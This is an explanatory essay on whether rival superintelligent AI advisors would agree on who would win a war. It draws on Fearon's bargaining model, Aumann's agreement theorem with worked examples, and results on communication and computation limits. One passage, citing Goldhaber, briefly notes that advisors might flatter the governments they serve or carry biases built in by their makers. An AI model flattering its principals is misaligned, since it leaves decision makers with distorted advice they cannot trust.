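# Whether Rival Superintelligent Advisors Would Agree on Who Would Win a War

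## How different estimates of who would win can lead to war

Two countries can go to war because each expects to do better in the fighting than the other thinks it will. A deal that looks fair to one government then looks like surrender to the other, so they can't agree on terms. Historians and political scientists have discussed this cause of war for decades, and they usually attribute the mismatch to wishful thinking or military secrets.

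Superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human expert, could in principle remove much of the mismatch between rivals' estimates. Suppose two rival states each had a superintelligent advisor that served only that state and told its leaders its true estimates. If the advisors were equally capable, they might well make the same forecast of a war. A theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 lends this idea some support. Roughly, rational agents who start from the same assumptions cannot knowingly go on holding different estimates of the same event. If the theorem applied to the advisors, one of the standard explanations of war might no longer hold. To judge whether it would, we first need to know how disagreement about the odds leads to war.

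### Why war is puzzling, and the bargaining model

War destroys lives and property, so both sides would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division the war would produce. In his influential paper *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon focuses on why states fight anyway, and he argues that several familiar explanations don't answer the question. Greed doesn't, because a greedy government would rather have the gains without a war. The lack of a world government explains why nobody stops a state from attacking, but not why the state would do better by attacking than by negotiating a deal that avoids the destruction.

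In Fearon's model, states A and B dispute a prize of size 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. War costs A a share a of the prize's value and costs B a share b. On average, fighting is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. These values add up to 1 − a − b, which is less than the whole prize, so a peaceful division can always give both sides more than they expect from war.

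A will accept any share of the prize above p − a. B will let A have any share below p + b. Political scientists call the shares between these limits the bargaining range, and its width is a + b, the total cost of the war. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) calls the lower limit A's minimal demand and the upper limit B's maximal concession.

In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. For the same reason, as Slantchev points out, even a side that is certain to lose may keep something. If A is sure to win but would spend 10% of the prize on winning, A does better to accept 95% without a fight and leave B the rest.

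The costs in this model are relative to the stakes. A cost of 10% could represent a terrible war over something that leaders value enormously, or a skirmish over a fishing ground. Fearon also assumes that there is a true probability of victory, which both sides know exists even if they don't know its value, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the prize can be divided finely enough for some division to fall inside the range. Some prizes may be impossible to divide, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy, but Fearon finds this a weak explanation of most wars because governments can usually make up the difference with money or concessions on other issues.

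### When the two sides' estimates differ

So far both sides have used the same p. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 70%, B puts A's chance at only 40%, and war would cost each side 10% of the prize. A then demands at least 60% of the prize and B will give at most 50%, so no division satisfies both. If they agreed on any figure, such a division would exist. If both put A's chance at 55%, every division that gives A between 45% and 65% is better than war for both.

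The table adds two further cases, with costs of 10% for each side throughout.

| A's estimate of A's chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Least A will accept | Most B will give | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 45% | 65% | Deal possible |
| 70% | 40% | 60% | 50% | No deal |
| 60% | 45% | 50% | 55% | Deal possible, narrowly |
| 40% | 70% | 30% | 80% | Deal possible, with much room |

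In the 60–45 case, A gives itself a 60% chance of winning and B gives itself 55%. These add up to 115%, and political scientists call it mutual optimism when the total exceeds 100%. Here it narrows the bargaining range but does not close it. In the last row, both sides are pessimistic about their own chances, and their disagreement makes a deal easier to reach.

Let p now be A's estimate of its own chance of winning and q be B's estimate of A's chance. A deal exists when the least A will accept, p − a, is no more than the most B will concede, q + b. This is equivalent to p − q ≤ a + b, so A's estimate can exceed B's by no more than the total cost of war. At exact equality, only one division is possible, and it leaves both sides indifferent between peace and war.

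So the same disagreement about who would win can lead to war in one dispute but not in another. If each side expected its losses from a war to equal half the value of what was at stake, no disagreement about the odds could eliminate the range of settlements both would accept, even if both were certain of victory. When both expect small losses, a small disagreement is enough to eliminate it. In Fearon's money example, fighting costs the two players $20 each, so if both are sure of winning, each holds out for $80 of the $100.

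This account naively assumes that each side keeps its estimate whatever the other does. A sensible government might take a rival's readiness to fight as a sign that the rival knows something it doesn't, and revise its own odds of winning.

### Blainey's thesis and Fearon's two explanations

Disagreement about strength is central to *The Causes of War*, first published in 1973 by the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey. Blainey argued that war usually follows when both sides have "conflicting estimates of their bargaining power". Slantchev and Tarar treat this line as the classic statement of the view in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011). Blainey surveyed some three centuries of wars and found that most nations entered them too optimistic. Leaders on each side expected victory, though it was "obviously impossible" for both to win, as Blainey is quoted in *The Paradoxes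 of War*, Lehmann's review of the book's 2025 edition. Lehmann adds the example of Vladimir Putin, who expected in 2022 that the invasion of Ukraine would be over in weeks.

According to an early notice in Kirkus Reviews, Blainey also believes that peace comes when the combatants roughly agree on their relative strength, and that a clear advantage for one side prevents more wars than a balance of power does. The bargaining model suggests this is because two governments have less room to disagree about who would win when one side is plainly stronger.

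Two governments can look at the same armies and reach very different estimates of who would win. Their leaders may believe their own rhetoric about braver soldiers. Able and honest analysts may read a complicated situation differently, because nobody can fully work out how new weapons, doctrine and tactics will combine. Or one side may have private information, meaning facts relevant to the war that the other side does not know. Blainey emphasized the first explanation, writing of national moods that have no basis in fact. Fearon accepts only private information as a fully rational source of disagreement. He follows the economist John Harsanyi, who held that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same beliefs.

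A superintelligent advisor would presumably be immune to patriotic rhetoric and handle complexity far better than a general staff. If bias and complexity cause most of the conflicting estimates, such advisors might prevent many wars, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any theorem. Fearon suspected that limited reasoning might well matter more than secrets about military strength. If secrets often mattered, diplomatic records should show leaders lowering their estimates of their own chances when an adversary refused to back down, and Fearon did not know of one clear case. This is one scholar's reading of the archives as of 1995, so it is only modest evidence that better analysis would help.

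Fearon's first explanation of war between rational states is that they have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Private information alone would not be enough, because both sides know that their estimates rest on partial knowledge, and both could gain by pooling what they know, agreeing on an estimate and finding a settlement they prefer to war. But a state may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide its war plan because revealing it could ruin the plan. Statements alone do little to solve this problem. In Fearon's model, if tough talk got a state a better offer, it would talk tough whatever its true position, so its rival would learn nothing from the talk.

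Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. If "almost certainly" means 90%, the two estimates were 40 percentage points apart, and a deal was possible only if the two sides' combined losses from fighting would have equaled at least 40% of the value of what was at stake. Much of the gap came from things that only Japan knew. It had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its own army. Most historians who have studied the case think Japan would have accepted a compromise. But Japan could not close the gap by announcing that its army was good, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made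 winning less likely.

Fearon's second explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side would later gain by breaking it, even though both agree on the facts. Suppose the costs of war are still 10% for each side, and both agree that A wins 70% of the time if it attacks first but only 40% of the time if B does. A will hold back only if peace gives it at least 60%, and B will hold back only if A gets no more than 50%. These are the same limits as in the failed negotiation above, where the two sides disagreed about who would win. Both would still prefer some divisions to a war, but neither can trust the other to keep to one. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to prevent a deal on their own, and thinks they more often narrow the range of possible deals and so worsen other problems.

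Preventive war works in a similar way. A declining state may attack now because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and the rising rival cannot credibly promise to be lenient later. German leaders in 1914 had this fear about Russia's growing military power. Agreement does not prevent such a war, and Fearon notes that it is even part of the cause. If two advisors both forecast that B's position would collapse within five years, B's leaders would see the danger more clearly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts related games to the rivalry over powerful AI. In its version, one state may soon gain a decisive advantage, and another may strike first because it cannot tell whether the leading state would use that advantage to override its sovereignty.

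### The convergence argument

In a 2017 discussion on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, one writer argued that war wastes resources and happens only because two agents hold different beliefs about its likely outcome, so at least one of them must be wrong. "Sufficiently rational agents will never go to war," the writer concluded. Instead, they would agree about the likely outcome and "trade resources in that proportion". In the bargaining model, this means giving A a share equal to p, which always lies inside the range.

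Another participant, who was reminded of reading Jim Fearon, was willing to believe that superintelligences might overcome commitment problems. This participant was less comfortable setting private information aside, since agents who face a real prospect of war have reasons to keep secrets and exaggerate. The first writer suggested that the side with a hidden advantage could let the other side check it by an agreed procedure, and the other side could commit beforehand to concede more if the check confirmed the advantage. One objection was that merely revealing that an advantage exists may weaken it. The first writer still expected bargaining to prevail, but admitted that "we know almost nothing about" bargaining between AIs.

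Stating the optimistic view carefully requires two terms from probability theory. A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner assigns before seeing some evidence, and a posterior is the set it assigns afterwards. Suppose an advisor gives even odds that a rival's air defences work, then sees a test report that is twice as likely if they work as if they don't. Its odds double from 1:1 to 2:1, so its posterior is about 67%. A second advisor that started at 20% and saw the same report would move from 1:4 to 2:4, a posterior of about 33%. Both reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but they still disagree widely because their priors were so different. Theorists say that two reasoners have a common prior when they would assign the same probabilities given the same evidence.

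The convergence argument also requires common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when both sides know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

1. Each advisor reasons well enough to draw the right conclusions from its evidence.
2. The two advisors have a common prior.
3. Their estimates of who would win become common knowledge between them.
4. Therefore, by Aumann's theorem, their estimates match.
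5. Disagreement about the outcome of a war is what makes private information dangerous.
6. Therefore, once both sides' leaders act on the advisors' estimates, private information no longer causes war.

The first three steps are assumptions about the advisors, and the fifth is an assumption about war that draws heavily on Blainey. The conclusion is fairly modest because it does not resolve commitment problems, which could still cause war even if the argument fully succeeded.

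The two sides can reach a deal without agreeing exactly, as long as the gap between their estimates is smaller than the total cost of war. In the earlier example, if advisors moved the estimates from 70% and 40% to 62% and 45%, the gap would be 17 points, less than the total cost of 20, and a deal would exist. The permitted gap is smallest when leaders expect to win with few losses, for example through a sudden disabling strike. The estimates would then have to match almost exactly.

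Step 3 may be harder than it first appears, because an advisor's honesty with its own government does not make that government honest with its rival. Japan's leaders in 1904 had a good estimate and strong reasons to conceal its basis, and a better estimate would not have changed those reasons. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how AI systems might fail when they interact, cites Fearon on this point and warns that general progress in AI may not solve such problems by default, because they come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability. Step 5 is also open to challenge. Fearon argues that two states can agree completely about the odds and still fight if one misjudges the losses the other is willing to bear.

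*Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber's essay mainly about how the world could avoid a runaway acceleration in AI, makes a broader and more hopeful case for AI advisors. In one scenario, every government listens to trusted advisors. Decision makers then understand the game they are in and know that their rivals are weighing the same strategic advice, which turns an adversarial game into a cooperative one. The advisors also recommend hardware and institutions that would let governments verify what others are doing. Goldhaber requires the advisors to have good methods for finding the truth and, separately, methods similar enough for each to trust the others' reasoning. In a footnote, Goldhaber suggests that good methods might by themselves produce shared ones, through Aumann's theorem, but keeps the requirement separate because real advisors would not be perfectly rational.

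Goldhaber also warns that advisors might flatter the people they serve, that their makers might build in biases, and that it may be too hard to check whether their advice is any good. Any of these problems could lead a government to ignore its advisor or to follow a bad one. The convergence argument assumes that these problems don't arise. The sections that follow also assume that the advisors tell their leaders what they really believe and that the leaders act on it.

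## What Aumann's agreement theorem proves

The fourth step of the convergence argument depends on a theorem from *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Aumann proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. This holds even if neither knows what evidence the other has, and even if one has read a thousand intelligence reports and the other a single telegram.

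People with different evidence often hold different estimates, and the theorem allows this. It rules out only differences that are common knowledge, which is a much stronger condition than each person knowing the other's estimate.

### States, information and common knowledge

Aumann's model starts with a list of possible states of the world. Each state is a complete description of everything relevant to the war, such as whether the radar works and what each side's spies have found. Exactly one state is true. An event, such as the success of an offensive, is the set of states in which it happens. The common prior gives every state a probability.

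Each advisor's partition represents what it has learned. The partition divides the list of states into groups called cells, with every state in exactly one cell. An advisor knows which cell contains the true state but can't distinguish between the states in that cell. The advisor's posterior for an event is the share of the cell's prior probability that belongs to states in which the event happens.

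Suppose side A is considering an offensive against side B. There are nine equally likely states of the world, and the offensive succeeds only in states 3 and 4.

| | Cells | Estimate of success in each cell |
|---|---|---|
| A's advisor | 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 | 1/3, 1/3, 0 |
| B's advisor | 1–4, 5–8, 9 | 1/2, 0, 0 |

The true state is 1, so the offensive would fail, but neither advisor knows this. A's advisor knows only that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and estimates the chance of success at 1/3. B's advisor also considers state 4 possible, so its estimate is 1/2.

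An advisor knows something if it holds in every state of the advisor's current cell. By that definition, each advisor knows the other's estimate, because B's advisor would estimate 1/2 in all of states 1 to 3 and A's advisor would estimate 1/3 in all of states 1 to 4. They can still disagree because the estimates are not yet common knowledge. B's advisor can't rule out state 4, where A's advisor would be unable to rule out states 5 and 6, in which B's advisor would estimate 0. So B's advisor does not know that A's advisor knows B's estimate.

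Let K(E) be the set of states in which both advisors know that event E has happened. E is common knowledge in the states that belong to all of the sets K(E), K(K(E)), K(K(K(E))), and so on without end. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) gives a modern statement of an equivalent definition that avoids this infinite series. A set of states is self-evident if, whenever the true state is in the set, both advisors know that it is. Such a set consists of whole cells of A's partition and also of whole cells of B's. An event is common knowledge if the true state belongs to some self-evident set and the event happens in every state of that set.

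The smallest self-evident set around a state contains every state that can be reached from it by a chain in which one advisor or the other cannot tell each state from the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* describes this as reachability. A's advisor can't tell state 1 from state 3, B's can't tell 3 from 4, A's can't tell 4 from 6, B's can't tell 6 from 8, and A's can't tell 8 from 9. The chain spans the whole list, so the only self-evident set containing state 1 is the set of all nine states. Both advisors know that state 9 is not the actual state, but this is not common knowledge between them.

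### The proof

Suppose it is common knowledge that A's advisor estimates the chance of success at r and B's advisor estimates it at s.

1. By the definition of common knowledge, the true state lies in a self-evident set Z, and in every state of Z the two estimates are r and s.
2. Z consists of whole cells of A's partition. In each of these cells, success accounts for a fraction r of the prior probability.
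3. A quantity that makes up a fraction r of every part makes up a fraction r of the whole. So success accounts for a fraction r of the probability of Z.
4. Z also consists of whole cells of B's partition, so by the same reasoning success accounts for a fraction s of the probability of Z.
5. Both advisors have the same prior, so success accounts for only one fraction of Z. Therefore r = s.

The proof relies almost entirely on the fact that advisors with a common prior must have the same average estimate across Z. In the offensive example, Z is the whole list of states. A's advisor estimates 1/3 in six states and 0 in three, and B's estimates 1/2 in four and 0 in five, so both average 2/9. Before the advisors have spoken, their estimates in any one state can differ because each advisor's estimate varies from cell to cell. Once the estimates are common knowledge, they no longer vary, so each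 equals its own average and the two must match.

The proof uses the common prior only at step 5, but fails without it. If the advisors gave the states in Z different prior probabilities, r could be correct under one advisor's prior and s under the other's, without contradiction. A later section considers whether equally capable advisors would have a common prior.

The proof does not require the advisors to share a theory of war. *Aumann's theorem beyond ontology* (Cepollaro and Di Biagio, 2026) proves a version of the theorem that doesn't assume the world has a definite state before anyone measures it, which physicists who study quantum measurement disagree about. In this version, the advisors need to share only a probability for each combination of what one observes, what the other observes, and how the event turns out, and to update by the ordinary rule of conditional probability. So one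 advisor could simulate battles while the other extrapolated from history, as long as both gave the same probability to every such combination. That is still a lot to share, because the combinations include every secret that either side might discover.

### Reaching agreement by exchanging numbers

The theorem concerns what must be true once the estimates are common knowledge, but its proof gives no procedure for making them common knowledge. John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis supplied one in 1982. They proved that if two people with a common prior and a finite list of states take turns announcing their posteriors, each updating on what the other announces, they eventually stop changing their minds, and by then they agree. The two had come across Aumann's paper as students in 1977, and they recall in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that neither they nor their adviser, the economist Kenneth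 Arrow, could believe it.

Suppose the two advisors in the offensive example announce their numbers simultaneously in each round. After each round, each advisor discards every state in which the other would have announced a different number.

| Round | A's advisor | B's advisor | States still possible to someone who hears only the announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 |
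| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1, 2, 3 |

In round 1, A's announcement of 1/3 rules out states 7, 8 and 9, where A's advisor would have announced 0. B's announcement of 1/2 rules out states 5 to 9. Neither advisor learns anything about the offensive, because each had already ruled out those states privately. But it is now common knowledge that those states are ruled out, and this changes what A's advisor would announce in state 4. Before these announcements, it could not have told state 4 from states 5 and 6. Now it would know that the state was 4 and announce certain success.

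In round 2, A's advisor announces 1/3 again, which rules out state 4. B's advisor repeats 1/2, which rules out nothing, because it would have announced 1/2 in any of states 1 to 4. B's advisor is left with states 1, 2 and 3, and in round 3 it announces 1/3. That set is now self-evident to both advisors, and the exchange is over. If the advisors took turns, starting with A's, the announcements would be 1/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/3.

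A's advisor changes B's mind by repeating the same estimate. It doesn't disclose any evidence about A's forces or explain how it reached its figure.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 2023 that almost any finite sequence of probability announcements could open a conversation between two perfectly rational people with a common prior. One advisor could say 25% and the other 75% a thousand times before they agreed. The only restriction is that if either announces 0% or 100%, the other has to agree at once, because a rational person who claims certainty is in effect claiming to have a proof. Anyone who tested the theorem by watching two forecasters would therefore learn little from seeing them still disagree at the end.

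Matching announcements don't guarantee that the two sides agree. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis describe a conversation in which each person announces 1/4 twice, and then both change to 3/4. A shorter conversation built the same way uses 80 equally likely states. A's advisor knows which row of the table contains the true state, and B's advisor knows which column.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
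|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 9 successes, 3 failures | no states | 24 failures |
| Row 2 | no states | 3 successes | 9 failures |
| Row 3 | 24 failures | 8 successes | no states |

Suppose the true state is in row 1 and column 1. A's advisor speaks first and announces 25%, as it would have in any row, so B's advisor learns nothing. B's advisor also announces 25%. It would have announced 100% in column 2 and 0% in column 3, so A's advisor now knows the state is in column 1. Of the 12 states in row 1 and column 1, 9 are successes, so A's advisor announces 75%. It would have announced 0% in row 3, so B's advisor can tell the row is 1 and agrees on 75%.

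After the first two announcements, A's advisor has already moved to 75%, so the governments would be mistaken to base a settlement on 25% as a shared forecast. If war would cost each side 10% of the prize, B would offer A at most 35%, and A would demand at least 65%. The advisors would have to continue until neither could learn anything more from the other's announcements.

### What each advisor must know about the other

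B's advisor could rule out state 4 only because it knew what A's advisor would have concluded there. In a 1987 paper summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aumann acknowledged that the theorem implicitly assumes the partitions are common knowledge, because a full description of a state includes what each person would consider possible in it.

The theorem doesn't require rivals to tell each other about their intelligence sources, because uncertainty about those sources can be handled by adding to the list of possible states. If B's advisor doesn't know whether A has a spy on B's general staff, the list must include some states in which A has the spy and some in which A doesn't. The common prior must cover the added states too, so both advisors have to start with the same probability that A has such a spy.

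Aumann also defended the assumption of a finite list of possibilities by arguing that people treat only a limited number of salient ones as real. This assumption is a serious restriction in war because one side may have a weapon that the other has never thought of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Eddie Dekel and colleagues showed in 1998 that standard models of this kind are unsuited to representing such unawareness. A superintelligent advisor would presumably overlook fewer possibilities than a general staff, but a superintelligence would also have designed the other side's weapons, which could make them harder to anticipate.

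The advisors must also have common knowledge that both update correctly. If B's advisor suspected a flaw in the reasoning of A's advisor, it could attribute any difference in their estimates to that flaw and keep its own estimate. Exchanging announcements also works only if both advisors report their estimates honestly, which their leaders might not allow.

### What agreement leaves open

Two advisors can agree without using all the information they have between them. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, each advisor sees a different one, and both must estimate the chance that the coins match. Each would announce 50% whether it saw heads or tails, so the announcements reveal nothing about the coins, and the agreement is common knowledge from the start. If the advisors told each other what they had seen, both would know whether the coins match.

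In a military version, A's advisor knows whether A will attack in the north or the south, and B's advisor knows in which of the two B has put its reserves. The attack succeeds if the reserves are in the other place. If each side is equally likely to have chosen north or south, and the choices are independent, both advisors put the chance of success at 50%. They could exchange forecasts indefinitely without revealing either side's choice.

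This is encouraging for avoiding war. If both sides put A's chance at 50%, they have room for a settlement, even though an observer who knew both plans could already name the winner. Rivals could also sometimes agree without revealing the secrets they most want to keep. The coin case is unusually simple, however. In the offensive example, B's advisor did learn something from A's repeated announcement that only A's advisor had known.

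The advisors can agree on an inaccurate estimate. Suppose both begin with a 90% probability that a new missile defence works, when experience with similar systems would justify only 50%. If neither has any further evidence, they agree on 90%, and their agreement is common knowledge. The theorem holds for any common prior, even a poorly justified one. A shared error does not eliminate the bargaining range, though it may lead the sides to a settlement that one of them later regrets.

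Advisors can also agree on a probability without knowing the outcome. In the offensive example, they end up agreeing on a 1/3 chance of success for an offensive that would in fact fail. They would learn nothing more by pooling their information, because states 1, 2 and 3 would all remain possible, and the offensive succeeds in state 3. If state 3 were the true state and A's leaders attacked and won, that wouldn't show that either advisor had made a mistake.

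Extensions of the theorem cover decisions as well as probabilities. Pacuit and Yang describe one in which "like-minded" people cannot have common knowledge that they have reached different decisions. People are like-minded, roughly, if each would adopt the other's decision on learning that the other knew at least as much. Advisors to opposing governments aren't like-minded in this sense, because they serve different interests. One could recommend an attack and the other resistance, even if both used the same forecast.

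### When the advisors are only nearly sure

Common knowledge is hard to create at a distance. In an example by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two friends want to meet at whichever branch of a restaurant their favourite chef is working at that day. Only one of them knows which branch that is. She e-mails the other if it is the riskier branch, where anyone who turns up alone has to pay a very high parking fee. Their computers automatically confirm every message, including confirmations, but each message has a small chance of getting lost. Eventually one does, so the chain ends without producing common knowledge. Rubinstein proved that, however long the chain, two fully rational players would both go to the safe branch, as if they had never communicated.

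The agreement theorem is less fragile, and it would have little to do with real advisors if it weren't. In 1989 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet replaced knowledge with belief at some minimum level of confidence, which they called p. This p is unrelated to the p in the bargaining model, which stood for A's chance of winning. A person p-believes an event if they give it a probability of at least p. A set of states is evident p-belief if, whenever the true state is in the set, both people p-believe that it is. An event is common p-belief if the true state is in such a set and, throughout the set, both people p-believe the event.

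Monderer and Samet proved that if two people share a prior and their posteriors are common p-belief, those posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved this limit to 1 − p. So if the advisors' estimates are common belief at the 95% level, they differ by at most 5 percentage points. At 100%, they must be equal, as in Aumann's theorem.

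Neeman also showed that no lower limit holds in general. With p at 90%, his example amounts to 11 equally likely states, with success in states 1 to 10. A's advisor can tell only whether the state is 11, and B's can tell only whether it is 1. If the true state is 5, A's advisor is certain of success, while B's puts the chance of success at 90% because it can't rule out state 11. In any of states 2 to 10, each advisor is 90% sure that the state is in that range, so their estimates are common belief at the 90% level. The two estimates differ by exactly 10 points.

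Common p-belief requires more than each advisor being nearly sure of the other's estimate. At the start of the example about the offensive, each advisor was certain of the other's estimate, yet the estimates were 17 points apart. The highest level at which those estimates were common belief was 75%. The set that achieves this level is states 1, 2 and 3, which B's advisor gave a probability of only three in four because it couldn't rule out state 4. Neeman's limit at that level is 25 points, so a gap of 17 is allowed.

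In the bargaining model, a deal is still possible when the advisors' estimates differ by as much as the total cost of war. If that cost is 20% of the prize, the estimates need to be common belief only at the 80% level. If A could win with a sudden strike and the total cost were 2%, they would need to be common belief at the 98% level.

An imperfect channel can provide this near-certainty. Suppose A's advisor sends its estimate over a line that delivers 99% of messages, and nobody replies. If the message arrives, B's advisor knows what it contains, and A's advisor is 99% sure that it arrived. That single message makes A's estimate common belief at the 99% level. Monderer and Samet similarly found that if the two friends' computers sent no confirmations and the line was reliable enough, going to the riskier branch together after a message would be a stable plan.

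Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026) extend these results to vaguer knowledge in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*. They allow two kinds of departure from exact common knowledge. Each person may be slightly wrong about which states the supposedly shared set contains, and the event in question may fail to hold in a small part of that set. They prove that if two people have this approximate common knowledge that their estimates lie within certain ranges, the estimates can differ only by a limited amount, which depends on the size of the departures and the widths of the ranges. An advisor could therefore apply the result without knowing its rival's exact estimate. They also cover people who exchange estimates over a noisy channel. Like the earlier limits, theirs assumes a common prior.

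## Agreement between reasoners with limited time and computing power

The agreement theorem assumes that each advisor knows everything that follows from its evidence. If such an advisor had the full designs of a missile and a radar, it would know at once how often the radar would detect the missile. A real advisor would have to calculate this, and even a superintelligence is a finite computer that may not finish in time. Until it finishes, it can only estimate what its evidence implies. Researchers call this logical uncertainty.

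Logical uncertainty can lead two advisors to disagree even when they know the same facts. In Aumann's model, a mathematical truth holds in every possible state of the world, so a perfect reasoner is always certain of it. Two advisors that lacked the time to prove it might assign it probabilities of 30% and 60%.

The model also requires each advisor to calculate a probability for every possible state of the world. If a war depended on just 10,000 yes-or-no facts, there would be 2^10,000 possible states, a number with more than 3,000 digits. So the first premise of the convergence argument, that each advisor draws the right conclusions from its evidence, is never exactly true, though it may be close enough to true for the advisors' estimates to converge.

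### How many messages agreement takes

Honest and rational people might disagree because reaching agreement would take an absurdly long conversation or calculations they can't do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected to find something like this when he began the work that became *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), but his results mostly suggested that these limits don't explain disagreement.

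Aaronson requires only approximate agreement. Two advisors with a common prior approximately agree when their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. They take turns announcing their estimates, as in the exchange Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis studied. Aaronson proved that they reach approximate agreement after at most 1/(δε²) messages. For a gap of 10 percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, the limit is 1/(0.05 × 0.1²), or 2,000 messages.

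This limit is the same however complicated the subject is, because the proof depends only on the estimates, not on the knowledge behind them. It uses the average of an advisor's squared estimate over all possible states, weighted by the prior. This average square rises as the advisor learns more, since its estimates spread out towards 0 and 1. After one advisor announces its estimate, the other knows at least as much as the announcement conveyed, so the listener's average square exceeds the speaker's by exactly the average squared gap between their estimates. As long as the gap has at least a 5% chance of exceeding 10 points, each message adds more than 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.0005. The average square cannot exceed 1, so this can't happen more than 2,000 times.

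If war would cost the two sides 20% of the prize in total, they can tolerate a 20-point gap, and 500 messages are enough at the same 5% failure rate. If the total cost were 2%, 50,000 would be enough. Computers could exchange that many numbers very quickly if they could work out what to send.

The messages can also be as short as two bits. In another version, the advisors imagine a third party who shares their prior and hears every message but has no evidence of its own. Each advisor announces only whether its estimate is well above, well below or close to the third party's. Aaronson's limit for this version is 3,072/(δε²) messages, which is about 6 million in the 10-point case, or about 1.5 megabytes in total. He did not try to reduce this limit.

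These conversations would be very unlike human arguments. Suppose B's advisor has said 40% and A's advisor replies with 70%. A's advisor should then expect the next estimate from B's advisor to be 70% on average. It might be 60% or 80%, depending on what else B's advisor knows, but A's advisor has no reason to expect it to rise only to 45%.

However, the 5% failure rate comes from the advisors' own prior. Before the conversation starts, both assign a 95% probability to ending up within 10 points of each other. If the real war is of a kind that both considered extremely unlikely, the theorem puts no limit on how long they will take to agree. Aaronson suspects that in some cases, guaranteeing agreement in every possible state would require more communication the more the advisors know. A war fought with unfamiliar weapons could be such a case.

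### The computation behind each message

To learn from a rival's announcement, an advisor must work out what the rival would have announced in each possible state. After the first message, this reasoning becomes nested. A's advisor has to consider what B's advisor would have concluded from A's last message, which depends on what B's advisor thought A's advisor would have said in other states, and so on back to the first message.

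Aaronson's solution is random sampling. He assumes that each advisor can evaluate the disputed quantity, here the chance of victory, for any fully described state. He also assumes that it can draw random samples of the states that either advisor would consider possible given particular evidence. A's advisor samples states that fit its own evidence. For each one, it samples the states that B's advisor would then consider possible, and it continues this way for as many levels as there are messages. If it drew just 10 samples each time, a conversation of 10 messages would need about 11 billion samples.

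Small errors in these estimates could ruin the original procedure. In the offensive example, B's advisor ruled out states of the world in which A's advisor would have announced a different number. If A's advisor had miscalculated slightly, B's might have ruled out the true state. Aaronson therefore has both advisors add a little random noise to every announcement, so that it makes some states more or less likely without ruling out every state that doesn't match it exactly. The limit on the number of messages only doubles, to 2/(δε²).

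With enough samples, even a referee with unlimited computing power who knew the true state and read the whole conversation could hardly tell whether the advisors were perfect reasoners or finite computers imitating them. The number of samples needed doesn't grow with the number of facts the advisors know.

No computer could carry out Aaronson's procedure, however intelligent the program running on it. Advisors who only want to be within 50 points of each other half the time would need more than 2^36,864 calls to the two basic operations. For a 10-point gap and a 5% failure rate, his formula gives a number more than 200 billion digits long.

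This is the amount of computation needed by one general method that uses no knowledge of its subject, and other methods may well need less. Aaronson's procedure has to draw a huge number of states and discard most of them because they don't fit the conversation so far. An advisor that understood war could presumably go straight to the states that do fit. Aaronson expects the computation actually needed to be lower for this reason, but he didn't prove that it would be practical, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) still lists the conditions for computationally efficient agreement as an open question.

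If two equally capable advisors each have n bits of memory, it seems that neither could represent every possible state of both memories. Aaronson does not solve this problem but gives some reasons to think it is manageable. Only a small part of each memory is likely to be relevant to the topic, and the nested reasoning probably becomes simple after a few levels. For example, A's advisor may have little idea what evidence B's advisor has about the war, but it probably has a good idea of why B's advisor holds its views about A's advisor.

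### Calibration instead of perfect reasoning

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) shows that agreement can be reached in the same number of messages under much weaker assumptions. Its main example is a doctor and a medical AI model that see different information about each patient. Every day they take turns predicting a patient's outcome until they nearly agree, and then learn the outcome.

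A forecaster is calibrated if the events it considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Collina and colleagues require a slightly stronger condition called conversation calibration. For example, on the days when the doctor said 45% in the second round and the model answered 60% in the third, the event should happen 60% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of consecutive predictions. Neither party has to use the whole conversation perfectly, and they don't need a common prior, or any prior.

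This is enough because each substantial disagreement improves accuracy. If the model is calibrated on the days when the doctor predicts 45% and it replies with 60%, its average squared error on those days is lower than the doctor's by 0.15², the square of the gap. Squared error can't fall below zero, so large disagreements can't continue for long. Over enough days, the parties come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. They also end up with more accurate predictions than either began with. Collina and colleagues give an efficient way to turn any prediction model into one that approximately meets the condition, whoever the other party is.

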